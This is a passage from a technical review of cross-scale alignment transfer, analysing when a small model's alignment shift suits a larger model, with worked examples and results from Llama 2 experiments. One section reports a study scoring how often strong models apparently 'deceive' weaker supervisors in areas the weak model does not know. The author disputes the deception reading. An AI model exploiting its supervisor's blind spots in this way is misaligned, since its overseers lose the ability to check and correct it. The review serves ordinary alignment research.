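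Tool use is a larger gap. In the mathematics experiments above, the model writes a solution and a checker marks the answer. An agent that runs commands and reads the results gets outside information at every step, some of which may not be in its pretraining data. Yue and colleagues suggest that training through such repeated interaction could take a model beyond what its base can do, but they did not test this. A small agent's alignment shift would also depend on which situations it reached during training. A larger model might get further into the same tasks and need to learn what to do there, and the small model's shift could not supply that knowledge.

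## Conditions for a small model's shift to suit a larger model

Cross-scale transfer is meant to reproduce the effect of aligning the large model directly. An exact formula gives its error at any position in a reply in terms of the two models' alignment shifts. This formula also gives the condition for transfer to work, and it includes neither the number of shifted tokens nor their style.

### The error at one position

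Take a prompt and the part of the reply already written. For each possible next token v, let d_L(v) be the shift that direct alignment would give the large model, and d_S(v) the small model's shift. If b_L(v) is the large base model's probability and Z is the sum that rescales the transferred probabilities, then:

- log-probability after direct alignment = log b_L(v) + d_L(v)
- log-probability after transfer = log b_L(v) + d_S(v) − log Z

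Subtracting the second line from the first leaves d_L(v) − d_S(v) + log Z. The KL divergence from the directly aligned model to the transferred one is the average of this quantity, weighted by the directly aligned model's probabilities:

KL = average of (d_L − d_S) + log Z

The error is zero only if d_L(v) − d_S(v) is the same for every token v that the large base model might produce. A constant difference cancels out because adding the same amount to every log-probability has no effect once the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. *Ambient LLMs* (2026) proves a bound for a model before and after training that also applies to any two next-token distributions. Here, it means the KL divergence is at most one eighth of the squared gap between the largest and smallest values of d_L − d_S.

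The earlier invented example with "Sure" shows that the two shifts can favour the same token and still fail the condition. Direct alignment raised the large model's probability of "Sure" from 0.04 to 0.70, while alignment raised the small model's from 0.50 to 0.55. The difference d_L − d_S is 2.77 for "Sure" and −1.06 for all other tokens. Adding log Z, which is −0.10, to the weighted average of this difference, 1.62, gives a KL divergence of 1.52, against an upper bound of 1.83.

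A small model's scores must reflect how much better one token is than another, as well as which is better. *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of three tokens with true values of 0, 1 and 2 and scores of 0, 1 and 4. The order is right, but the scores exaggerate the third token's advantage. The paper shows that scores weigh every small change in probabilities correctly only if they equal the true values multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The strength setting in transfer can correct for this multiplier, but only if the same multiplier is right throughout the reply.

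The error can also be large when few tokens shift. The KL divergence for a whole reply is the sum of the errors at all positions, averaged over replies from the directly aligned model. Positions where neither model shifts contribute nothing, so sparse shifts limit the number of errors but not their size. If a 200-token reply had the "Sure" mismatch at its first position and no other error, the average error would be under 0.008 per token, but the transferred model would open with "Sure" about 5% of the time instead of 70%.

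Ouyang and colleagues found that the changes were sparse and hypothesized that they hardly depend on model size. The sparsity does not establish this hypothesis, because rare changes can depend on size as much as common ones.

The KL divergence can be small even when transfer makes harmful replies much more likely, because it is an average that gives little weight to tokens the directly aligned model would almost never write. Suppose transfer gives a 10% probability to a harmful opening token that the directly aligned model would almost never write, and keeps the other tokens in the right proportions. One reply in ten would then start with the harmful token, but the KL divergence would be only about 0.1.

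### When both models share a reward

The condition holds for whole replies, however much the two base models differ, if alignment trains both models on the same reward r with the same KL penalty β and both reach the best possible result. Each model's shift for a whole reply is then r/β minus a constant that depends on the model and the prompt but not on the reply, so for a given prompt the two shifts differ only by a constant. Applying the small model's shift to whole replies from the large base model therefore gives exactly what direct alignment would have given. If the penalties differ, raising the probability ratio to the power of the small model's penalty divided by the large model's restores the match. Zhu and colleagues include such an exponent in their formula.

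This result requires both models to be optimal for the same reward. Every fine-tuned model is optimal for its own implicit reward, but training two models on the same data doesn't ensure that their rewards match.

Supervised fine-tuning, the method behind LIMA, shows how a small model's shift can be wrong for a larger one. It trains a model to produce replies with the same frequencies as the training data. Suppose half the replies in the data begin with "Sure", and both models learn this perfectly. The small base model began with "Sure" 25% of the time, so alignment doubled that probability and cut the probability of everything else by a third. The large base model already began with "Sure" 50% of the time, so it needed no change. Applying the small model's multipliers to it and rescaling gives 75%. In general, when fine-tuning succeeds perfectly at both sizes, the difference between the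 shifts equals the difference between the two base models' log-probabilities, which varies from token to token unless the base models already agree. Real fine-tuning on a thousand examples falls well short of a perfect match, so the size of the error in practice has to be measured by experiment.

*Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) trains an explicit reward model alongside one base model and then combines it with another. The paper proves that, if the rewards are not too extreme and the two base models are close, the new combination behaves much like the original fine-tuned model. The KL divergence between the two grows no faster than the square root of the divergence between the base models. This is of limited help for transfer to a much larger model, which people want because its predictions are different. The result also measures closeness to the original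 fine-tuned model, whereas an ideal transfer would be close to the large model after its own alignment.

### Why the result fails token by token

In practice, transfer applies the shift and rescales the probabilities one token at a time. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025), which uses a small reasoning model to guide a large one, derives a formula for the best result over whole replies and presents it as the mathematical basis for adding logits at each step. But the formula may not be exact when applied to single tokens, even if it is exact for whole replies.

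Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, work out what the best result for whole replies implies for each token. They give every partial reply a value, based on how well the base model would do if it finished the reply from there:

value = β × log(average of exp(r/β) over the base model's continuations)

The value is a kind of average reward that gives extra weight to good outcomes. It approaches the ordinary average when β is very large and the best reward the model could reach when β is very small. A token's alignment shift equals the value after the token minus the value before it, divided by β, so alignment makes a token more likely to the extent that the token raises the value.

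A token's value depends on how the model would continue after it. The same token can have a high value for a large model that can continue it well and a low value for a small model that can't. Transfer at one position is exact only if the two models' values differ by the same constant for every possible next token.

Other work defines value a little differently, but the value still depends on which model finishes the reply. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses the ordinary average reward when the base model finishes it. In *Transfer Q* (2024), Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues use the reward when the best possible model finishes it. They note that choosing the next token requires values for single tokens, while existing aligned models are trained on rewards for whole replies, so they propose estimating the token values from an aligned model's continuations.

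In an example with invented numbers that shows the effect, a model must choose between a short and a long way of solving a problem. The reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β = 0.5, exp(r/β) is 7.39 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The small model succeeds 20% of the time by the short route, so the average of exp(r/β) for that route is 0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.28, and its logarithm is 0.82. The other values are calculated the same way.

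| Model | Success, short route | Success, long route | Value ÷ β, short route | Value ÷ β, long route | Effect of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 60% | 0.82 | 1.58 | favours the long route by 0.75 |
| Large | 95% | 90% | 1.96 | 1.91 | favours the short route by 0.05 |

The small model should learn to take the long route, perhaps because writing out every step prevents mistakes. The extra steps hardly help the large model. The small model's shift multiplies the odds of the long route by 2.12, so a large base model that starts with even odds would then take it 68% of the time. After direct alignment, it would take it 49% of the time. Both models have the same reward and penalty, so this error comes entirely from their different chances of success.

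Transfer over whole replies would get this right even though it uses the same small model, because the small model's shift also affects the later tokens. For each route, the table below shows the factor by which alignment multiplies the small model's probability of a reply that ends in a correct answer.

| Route | Multiplier at the choice | Multiplier over the rest of the reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
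| Short | 0.64 | 3.24 | 2.08 |
| Long | 1.36 | 1.53 | 2.08 |

The total is the same for both routes because both answers are correct. The small model rarely succeeds by the short route, so the later tokens that lead to success there get a larger boost. Transfer over whole replies applies both multipliers together, so the large model takes the long route 49% of the time, as it would under direct alignment. Token-by-token transfer rescales the probabilities after the first choice, so the later multiplier of 3.24 can only move probability among ways of finishing the short route. It cannot restore the probability that route lost at the first choice.

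Transfer does little harm in this example. If the large model finished each route with its usual success rate, it would answer correctly 91.6% of the time after transfer and 92.6% after direct alignment. The unaligned large model would already be right 92.5% of the time, so transfer would slightly reduce its accuracy. The loss would be larger if the large model's success rate by the long route were 50% instead of 90%, because transfer would then reduce its accuracy from 72.5% to about 64%.

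Mismatched shifts do the most damage where the large base model is uncertain. If it had favoured the short route by 99 to 1, the small model's shift would have raised the long route's probability only to about 2%. Unfortunately, Akgül and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly changes tokens at uncertain positions.

Real models seem to face comparable choices, often early in a reply. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* found the largest changes at the opening of a solution. If the opening also sets the approach, an error there could make the rest of the solution follow the wrong one. In the mathematical analysis in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training multiplies a strategy's original probability by an exponential of the reward it earns on related training problems. This analysis covers a single model, but it suggests that two models that earn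 different rewards with the same strategy would learn different preferences.

All of this assumes that alignment has reached its best possible result, so that shifts measure changes in value. In actual models, differences in log-probability may not track success. Nguyen and colleagues compared the log-probabilities that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, assigned to the same solution when the prompt included a helpful explanation and when it included a plausible but wrong one. On AIME problems from 2025, the difference separated correct from incorrect solutions no better than chance. Reinforcement learning that used it reached 24.2% to 33.9% accuracy, compared with 64.2% when the only reward came from the final answer. On a set of biology questions, a similar score for Qwen3-8B separated correct from incorrect answers much better, and training with it helped. These scores come from adding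 text to the prompt, not from alignment training, and the experiments did not test transfer between model sizes. They are still a good reason to check what a log-probability difference measures before relying on it.

### Choices that depend on what a model can do

The condition gives some support to transferring purely stylistic changes. If people prefer replies that begin with a greeting, the reward for the greeting depends only on that choice, not on what the model can do afterwards. Each model's shift is then the same reward divided by the same penalty, apart from a constant, so transfer is exact for this choice, even token by token. The same should be roughly true of a closing offer of help or a preference for one spelling over another.

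Other stylistic choices depend a little more on the model. Starting a numbered list, for example, helps only if the model can keep it coherent. Zhu and colleagues tested a simple case with a reward for summaries within a fixed range of lengths. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce the shift of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and its summaries fell within the range about as reliably as those of the same large model trained on the reward directly. Controlling a summary's length requires little knowledge, so this is close to the most favourable case for transfer, but the result suggests that a shared reward can work in practice when ability hardly matters.

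The inference can fail because many tokens that look stylistic depend on what the model knows or can do, so they may not be equally useful to small and large models. "Perhaps" may be a polite habit or a sign that the model is unsure of a fact. A phrase such as "let me check" starts a longer solution method, which may help a small model much more than a large one.

Declining to answer is the clearest case. *R-Tuning* (2023) finds the training questions that lie outside a model's own knowledge, then builds training data that teaches the model to say "I don't know" to them. Two models that know different things would therefore need different training data for the same questions. The ability to decline carried over to other tasks, which suggests that models can learn a general habit of relying on what they know. But transferring the small model's shift would pass on its own refusals instead of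 that habit, as in the earlier example of a prompt that calls for honesty.

This is true even of some questions that no model should answer. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of fine-tuning that takes account of a model's knowledge, tests refusals with questions based on false premises or invented concepts. The right shift for these questions can still depend on the model's size, because the model has to distinguish invented words from rare real ones. A small model that has never learned a rare medical term may treat it as invented and decline to answer, and its shift would push a large model towards declining a question that the large model can answer.

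This is consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which does not claim that small and large models have the same knowledge and skill. The hypothesis could be entirely true of both models even if the best choice among answering, hedging and declining were different for each.

### Where the small model has nothing to teach

The small model's shift is also most reliable on the kinds of replies it was trained on. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to a fixed set of replies, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to replies that the small model writes. A large model may write arguments that the small one would never produce. One can still subtract the two small models' probabilities for that text, but training has not directly tested whether the difference is meaningful there.

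Training the large model to reproduce the shift does not remove the problem. Zhu and colleagues train the large model so that its shift matches the small model's on a fixed set of replies, and the large model has to generalise to everything else. There seems to be no published measurement of whether a small model's shift remains useful on a larger model's better replies, although researchers could test this by comparing the shifts on text from models of both sizes.

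Some of the most relevant evidence comes from experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) study what happens in areas that the strong model understands and the weak one does not. They first fine-tuned a weak model on 4,000 human comparisons of harmless and harmful replies. The weak model then labelled 4,000 more, which they used to train a strong model. The models ranged from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to newer ones such as Mistral-7B.

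In some runs, they added a goal that conflicted with harmlessness. One version directly rewarded harmful choices, and a more realistic version also trained the strong model on examples of helpfulness. They then identified the test cases that the strong model got right without the conflict but wrong with it. Their "deception score" is the share of these errors that fall in areas known to the strong model but unknown to the weak one. They counted an area as known if a model trained on the human labels gave the right answer with at least 75% confidence.

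The scores in the first set of experiments were about 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. They rose as the gap in ability between the two models widened. Using only correct, high-confidence labels did not reduce them. Having the weak model train a medium-sized model, which then trained the strong one, reduced them somewhat.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as strong models deceiving weak ones, but the result can be explained without deception. Where a weak model is unsure, its labels are close to neutral or often wrong, so they do less to counteract a competing goal. The areas known only to the strong model also grow as it becomes more capable. Yang and colleagues check whether this growth explains the result and find that, in one set of comparisons, the score grows faster than the areas do. The size of these areas is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but this doesn't show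 any intention to deceive. It is safer to conclude that alignment from a weak supervisor is least dependable where the supervisor lacks knowledge.

These experiments test weak labels, not alignment shifts, so they do not show that transfer would fail in the same way. A label contains the weak model's final output, including its mistakes, whereas a shift subtracts the small base model's predictions, which may remove some mistakes that were there before alignment. But the shift can only contain changes that alignment made in the small model. For example, suppose alignment trains a small model to refuse requests for dangerous drugs, and a user asks how to make one, using an obscure name that the small model does not recognise. The small model may treat the request as ordinary chemistry, and its shift may be near zero. The large base model, which does recognise the name, would then answer much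 as it would without the shift.

### The cost objection

Even if transfer worked well, developers might not need it. If a thousand examples or a short prompt are enough to align a model, they can align the large model directly and avoid mismatched shifts.

One reply is that training on few examples can still take a lot of computing. Mitchell and colleagues note that a team may be able to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter version of Falcon, a family of open models, but not the 180-billion-parameter version. Reinforcement learning is especially demanding because, as Ouyang and colleagues point out, it may require holding several models of the same size in memory at once, including the one being trained, a fixed reference copy and a reward model. Short programs, in the sense used by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, can also take a lot of computing to find. Training a small model may be the only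 feasible way to do that work.

Transfer may also be useful when a user has no access to the large model's weights. Chakraborty and colleagues note that some developers expose only parts of a model, such as its logits, which makes fine-tuning impossible. Transfer can work without the weights, but the formula still needs a base model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so a service that returns only text, or only an assistant's probabilities, is not enough. The small models must also use the same tokens as the large one.

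Using the large model's outputs during training can also reduce the mismatch. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) includes the logits of the large model, or of a cheaper stand-in, while fine-tuning the small one, so the small model learns an adjustment that suits the combined system rather than only itself. According to the study, giving the large model too much weight during training can pass its errors on to the small model and weaken what the small model learns from the data. This approach is more promising than reusing a shift learned in isolation, but it requires at least some access to the large model during training.

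Chijiwa and colleagues argue for reusing one adjustment across several models, because developers regularly replace their base models and each replacement normally requires another round of fine-tuning. The models must share a vocabulary. Reuse reduces total computation only if the fine-tuning it avoids takes more computation than running extra models for every reply, since ordinary transfer uses both small models as well as the large base model. The two small models add relatively little computation when the base model is very large, and Chijiwa and colleagues' separate reward model reduces the extra models from two to one. Still, a busy service could eventually use more computation running the extra models than it would have used to align the new model once.

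Human feedback can also be scarcer than computing power. A developer may release an aligned small model without the human judgements used to train it, leaving the model's shift as the only available evidence of them. If the judgements are available, developers can usually train the large model on them directly. Feedback on a model's own outputs is harder to reuse, because a larger model would produce different outputs and need new judgements. Transferring the shift would save the most effort in this case, but this is also where the value of a choice depends most on which model makes it.

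## Moving only the shallow part of alignment from 7B to 13B

If purely stylistic changes are the most likely to suit a larger model, it makes sense to transfer only that part of alignment. Chen and colleagues tried this with Llama 2. They trained a correction so simple that, in their view, it could only restyle a reply, and measured how much of alignment it reproduced. They then trained a version of it on the 7-billion-parameter model and applied it to the 13-billion-parameter one.

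### Training only the output head

A language model ends in an output head, a matrix W that turns the last layer's hidden state h into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The hidden state is a list of numbers that summarises the text so far, and the logits are W × h. The layers below the head do all the combining of information from different parts of the text. The head can only reweigh tokens using what those layers have computed.

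Chen and colleagues freeze the base model's layers and train only an addition to the head, ΔW:

corrected logits = (W + ΔW) × h

They train ΔW by distillation. The base and aligned models receive the same text, and training adjusts ΔW to minimise the KL divergence from the aligned model's next-token distribution to the corrected one, summed over all positions. They avoid ordinary fine-tuning on outside data because it could add knowledge the aligned model lacks. They define superficial knowledge as whatever ΔW reproduces. They call the rest deep knowledge and attribute it to the model's ability to relate tokens to one another and draw conclusions from them.

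The training questions, about 3,100 in total, came from four datasets, and the test used other questions from the same four:

- GSM8K: 1,319 school mathematics problems, scored by the last number in the reply.
- ToxiGen: 2,800 prompts, some of them toxic, with a classifier scoring the toxicity of the replies.
- AdvBench: 100 harmful requests. A GPT model rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the harmful-reply rate is the share that received a 5.
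- TruthfulQA: 100 questions that invite common misconceptions. A reply counts if two judge models find it both true and informative.

### Results at the same size

The corrected head removed all measured harm and toxicity from both Llama 2 models. The harmful-reply rate fell from 66% to zero for the 7B base model and from 80% to zero for the 13B base model, matching the official chat versions. On mathematics and TruthfulQA, the correction recovered only part of the gain from alignment. The table's last column shows the fraction recovered, which is the corrected model's gain over the base model divided by the aligned model's gain.

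| Base model | Test | Base | Corrected head | Aligned | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Mathematics | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 53% |
| Llama-2-13B | Mathematics | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 22.4% | 27.7% | 44.0% | 25% |
| Qwen 3B | Mathematics | 63.8% | 67.0% | 72.3% | 38% |
| Llama-2-7B | TruthfulQA | 34% | 66% | 68% | 94% |
| Llama-2-13B | TruthfulQA | 23% | 55% | 71% | 67% |
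| Mistral-7B | TruthfulQA | 33% | 64% | 75% | 74% |
| Qwen 3B | TruthfulQA | 40% | 65% | 74% | 74% |

The share for mathematics varies from a quarter to more than three fifths, so how much of alignment is superficial in this sense depends on the base model and on how its developers post-trained it.

The perfect safety scores are limited evidence of safety because every AdvBench request is openly harmful. A correction that makes a refusal likely whenever the hidden state marks a request as harmful would score perfectly. None of the four tests measures whether the model wrongly refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, or whether it recognises disguised harmful ones. The result does suggest that the base model's hidden states already separate openly harmful requests from ordinary ones, and that for such harmful requests alignment has to do little more than link that distinction to a refusal.

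Chen and colleagues also measured the KL divergence at each position over 100 test samples. The base and aligned models differed most in the first ten or so tokens, much as Lin and colleagues had found. The corrected head brought the divergence there close to zero but did less at later positions. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that alignment is shallow at the start of a reply and deeper further on. Another explanation is that replies resemble each other more at the start. If most answers to mathematics problems start with "To find" or "Let's break", one fixed correction works for all of them, whereas the right token in the middle of a solution depends on the problem.

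### Right method, wrong total

In one GSM8K problem, a customer buys 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen mini cupcakes at $80 a dozen and 6 dozen mini cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices without multiplying by the quantities and answered $203. The aligned model calculated the cost of each item ($204, $160 and $330) and added them to get the correct total of $694.

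With the corrected head, the base model also opened with "To find the total cost" and worked through the items in turn. It got all three products right, but then gave their sum as $894. At the same point in its solution, the aligned model wrote a 6 where the base model's first choice was an 8. Chen and colleagues conclude that arithmetic needs information from several earlier tokens, which an adjustment to the head cannot gather.

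The paper gives two more examples. In one, about an alarm clock, the new format was enough for the base model to reach the right total of 22 rings. In the other, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The corrected model laid out its reasoning neatly but left out "three times a week" and answered 180 metres instead of 540.

The bakery example supports their conclusion about the sum, but it also shows how much a change of format can achieve. The frozen layers could already multiply 3 by 68, but the base model skipped that step and went straight to a total. When the corrected head opened the reply differently, the same layers continued from that new opening and worked through more of the calculation. A purely stylistic correction can therefore raise accuracy by bringing out an ability the base model already has, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict.

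### A correction for models of different sizes

ΔW cannot be moved directly to another model. It multiplies a hidden state, and Llama-2-7B's hidden states have 4,096 numbers while Llama-2-13B's have 5,120. Even at equal length, the same position in the list need not mean the same thing in two models. But both models have the same vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so Chen and colleagues use the base model's logits as the input instead:

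aligned logits − base logits = M × topk(base logits)

Here M is a matrix trained by distillation, as before, and topk keeps the k highest logits and sets the rest to zero. They learn M from Llama-2-7B and its chat version. To transfer it, they run only the large base model, multiply its top logits by M at each position, and add the result to the full set of logits.

Choosing k involves a trade-off, which they measure in two ways. The first is the share of shifted tokens (here, tokens where the two models' first choices differ) for which the aligned model's choice is among the base model's top k. This share rises with k. The second measures how similar the two sizes' logits are. They collect 1,000 sets of logits from each model on the same inputs and find the main directions in which each collection varies, V₇ and V₁₃. The similarity is then:

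similarity = ‖V₁₃ᵀV₇‖ ÷ √(‖V₁₃‖ × ‖V₇‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It is 1 if the two models' logits vary within the same space and 0 if the spaces are at right angles. It falls as k grows, because the logits of very unlikely tokens are closer to noise and differ more between models.

In a trial on ToxiGen, raising k to about 500 improved the map's token predictions on both models. Beyond that, accuracy levelled off on the 7B model and declined on the 13B one. Chen and colleagues suggest choosing k by the map's accuracy on the larger model, but they don't specify whose tokens count as correct there. If the correct tokens come from the aligned 13B model, choosing k this way requires already having the model that transfer is meant to replace.

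Cross-scale transfer usually adds the small pair's shift to the large model's logits, whatever the large model predicts. This map instead computes the shift on the 13B model from that model's own logits. An invented example shows why this might help. Suppose the small base model gives "##" a logit of 12 and "To" a logit of 10, and alignment halves the logit of "##", so that "To" leads by 4. The large base model gives them 16 and 10. Adding the small model's shift of −6 to the logit of "##" leaves the two tokens tied. Halving that logit subtracts 8 instead, and "To" gets a probability of 88%.

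The rule relies on the two models having logits on a similar scale. Adding 4 to both of the large model's logits would not change its probabilities, but the rule would then subtract 10 instead of 8, and the probability of "To" would be 98%. A similar scale is plausible for two Llama 2 models but much less certain for models from different families.

### The transfer to Llama-2-13B

The table compares the 7B model's map with other ways of aligning the same 13B base model. URIAL is the fixed prompt with three sample answers, and the LIMA row shows the base model fine-tuned on LIMA's examples.

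| Added to Llama-2-13B | Mathematics | Share of gap closed | TruthfulQA | Share of gap closed | Harmful-reply rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.6% | 0% | 23% | 0% | 80% |
| Map learned on 7B | 16.8% | 40% | 55% | 67% | 0% |
| URIAL prompt | 17.7% | 43% | 50% | 56% | 5% |
| LIMA's examples | 11.4% | 19% | 51% | 58% | 82% |
| Its own corrected head | 22.6% | 62% | 55% | 67% | 0% |
| Official alignment | 32.4% | 100% | 71% | 100% | 0% |

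A correction learned entirely from the smaller pair removed harmful replies from the larger model and did as well on TruthfulQA as the larger model's own corrected head. This is more direct evidence for transfer than any count of shifted tokens. Chen and colleagues add that the correction could beat other simple methods such as URIAL and LIMA. It beat LIMA on every measure and URIAL on safety. URIAL scored slightly higher on mathematics, but only by about 12 of the 1,319 problems, so the two are best considered equal there. On TruthfulQA the correction leads URIAL by five questions out of 100, but the margin of error on each score is about ten.

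A tie with URIAL is a poor result for the map because the comparison favours the map. Its training questions, which included 1,000 school mathematics problems, came from the same four datasets as the test questions, while none of URIAL's three examples involves mathematics. Chen and colleagues did not test the map on any kind of task missing from its training, so their experiment cannot show whether the map transfers a general way of answering or mainly how Llama-2-7B-Chat answers these four kinds of question.

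Direct training also seems to do better on mathematics. Llama-2-13B reaches 27.5% after 1,000 examples on Raghavendra and colleagues' fitted curve, compared with 16.8% for the map, although the prompts and training settings differed.

Chen and colleagues also applied the map to the 7B model it came from, which helps show how much it lost by changing models. There it raised the mathematics score from 3.7% to 11.1%, closing 38% of the gap, almost the same share as on the 13B model. Most of the shortfall on mathematics may therefore come from using top logits instead of hidden states, with little from the change of size. A map trained on the 13B pair's own logits would settle this, but they report none. The TruthfulQA results are harder to interpret because the map added 12 points on the 7B model and 32 on the 13B model. Chen and colleagues suggest that a larger model can make better use of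 the same superficial knowledge. With 100 questions, chance may also have contributed.

The transfer test used only one pair of models, both from the same family, and the larger has less than twice as many parameters as the smaller. Mistral and Qwen appear only in the same-size tests. Cross-scale transfer is most attractive when the large model is at least ten times bigger, but the two models' logits are likely to differ more at that ratio.

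A second experiment moved the map between models of the same size. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a dataset that looks benign but undoes safety training, which raised its harmful-reply rate from 0% to 96%. Adding the map lowered the rate to 8% and reduced the MMLU score only from 46.6% to 45.6%. URIAL's prompt left the harmful-reply rate at 93%, so the map had captured something about refusing that the prompt could not restore. However, because the map is applied to the logits, anyone who runs the model can leave it out.

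### Whether "linear" means "superficial"

A linear correction to the head is a good choice because, if it is enough to reproduce an aligned model's behaviour, the base model's frozen layers must already compute whatever that behaviour depends on. The share of the gap closed is therefore a useful lower limit on how much alignment relies on existing abilities.

It is less useful as a definition of style. Suppose a company changes its name after pretraining. A corrected head could raise the new name's logit whenever the hidden state represents that company. The model would then have learned a fact without any change to its layers. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) shows that matrices built from a model's logits over many prompts and replies have low approximate rank, meaning that a fairly small number of patterns account for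 most of their content. It also reports generating a reply to one prompt from a linear combination of the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts, so linear operations on outputs can evidently carry a reply's content as well as its tone.

A linear correction isn't small either. For Llama-2-7B, ΔW has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, about 131 million numbers, or roughly 262 megabytes at 16 bits each. As a full matrix, the transferable map M is larger still, with 32,000 × 32,000 entries, or about a billion. This helps explain why Vergara-Browne and colleagues got no short programs from training only the head. They compare the method to probing, which trains a simple classifier on hidden states to find out what a model represents, and note that probing researchers had already argued against counting only linearly encoded information.

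The opposite error is to call everything else deep. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the hidden state at one layer, with the rest of the model frozen. On average over six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 14.3% before training and 43.8% after full fine-tuning. A vector at the last layer, where it can only shift the logits, raised the score to 29.4%, about half the gain. A vector with the same number of entries at a middle layer raised it to 40.0%, or 87% of the gain. Much of the difference between those two scores would count as deep by Chen and colleagues' definition, yet it comes from training a few thousand numbers at a middle layer instead of the last one.

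The last-layer vector worked mostly by making the model open its solution with "To", the same word that replaced "##" in the bakery example. Adding "To" to the unmodified model's prompt gave about three quarters of the vector's benefit. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the equivalent word was "Step", and the last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap. Sinii and colleagues also found that vectors at earlier layers do not just reproduce the last-layer vector's effect, since their average effects on the final hidden state pointed in quite different directions from that vector.

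The words a vector favours also seem to depend on its layer. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained vectors for school mathematics on the same Llama model. A late layer's vector pointed towards linking words such as "because" and "therefore", while a middle layer's pointed towards words about checking steps. This fits the idea that a head correction captures the connecting phrases of a good solution but misses some of the habits behind it. The evidence is only suggestive, because another language model sorted the words into themes.

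### Later attempts to move linear changes

Chen and colleagues used logits because hidden states do not match across models. Later work suggests that a learned map between hidden states can partly overcome this. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) from the hidden states of Gemma-2B to those of Gemma-9B. When they used it to transfer steering vectors, the larger model's output changed as intended. For example, a vector from the small model made the large one write about dogs. The difference in model size is greater than in the Llama 2 test, but getting a model to mention a topic is much easier than getting it to answer well.

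*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports similarly successful transfer for an equally simple concept, positive or negative sentiment. A classifier that detects sentiment in the hidden states of Pythia-70m, a very small language model, scored 0.875 on Pythia-410m after a translation learned from 2,000 unlabelled pairs of hidden states. A classifier trained directly on the larger model scored 0.885, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) extends the approach from concepts to capabilities. It adds a direction derived from a source pair of models to the hidden states of a target model, matching layers at similar relative depths.

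Some evidence also suggests that such a translation works best at the top of the network. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) fitted linear maps between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct at several depths and found a usable correspondence only at the top. That would favour corrections near the output, like those of Chen and colleagues, over the middle-layer changes that recovered more of the gain in mathematics. But those two models come from different families, and Bello and colleagues' results suggest that models within one family may also correspond at other layers.

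None of these studies repeats the 7B-to-13B test over a wider difference in size. A correction that suits one model also may not suit a closely related one. Sinii and colleagues swapped sets of steering vectors, one vector per layer, between models of the same size and family. Vectors trained on base Qwen2.5-7B gave its instruction-tuned version 55% of the benefit of that model's own vectors. Vectors trained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the same instruction-tuned model worse at mathematics than it was with no vectors.

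## Experiments that transfer the whole alignment shift

Chen and colleagues transferred only the part of alignment that a linear correction could reproduce. Other researchers have transferred the whole alignment shift, usually between models that differ more in size. Some add the small model's shift to the large base model's predictions as it generates text. Others train the large model to reproduce the shift, so that it can run without the small one. In most of these experiments, the large model performs better with the shift than without it. How much this supports the superficial alignment hypothesis depends on what else the researchers compared it with.

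### Emulated fine-tuning in three model families

Mitchell and colleagues tested the transfer formula in 2023 and called the method emulated fine-tuning.

| Family | Large base model | Small pair supplying the shift | Large aligned model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 65B | Llama 7B and Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 33B |
| Llama 2 | 70B | Llama 2 7B and its chat version | Llama 2 70B chat |
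| Falcon | 180B | Falcon 7B and its instruct version | Falcon 180B chat |

The models answered 256 conversational requests from an Anthropic dataset and 256 questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 judged the replies' helpfulness by estimating the probability that a critical user would be satisfied, and their factuality by checking for factual errors. Mitchell and colleagues then rescaled the results so that the small aligned model scored 0 and the large one scored 1.

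On average, the transferred models made nearly 70% of the gain in factuality, but they gained less in helpfulness. Applying a large pair's shift to a small base model instead improved helpfulness more than factuality. These figures use the small aligned model as the zero point, so they aren't shares of the gap closed, which start from the large base model, whose scores the study doesn't give. This makes the test harder, because the small aligned model already works as an assistant.

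The factuality result fits the hypothesis, because the large model learned the facts in its larger pretraining run. The helpfulness result counts against the view that alignment is purely superficial. If alignment only selected a style that both models could already produce, the small model's shift should have made the large model about as helpful as its own alignment did. A defender could answer that a large model learns to select better, for example by recognising what a vague request calls for. That answer would be consistent with the hypothesis but would not justify transfer, because the small model could not supply the better selection.

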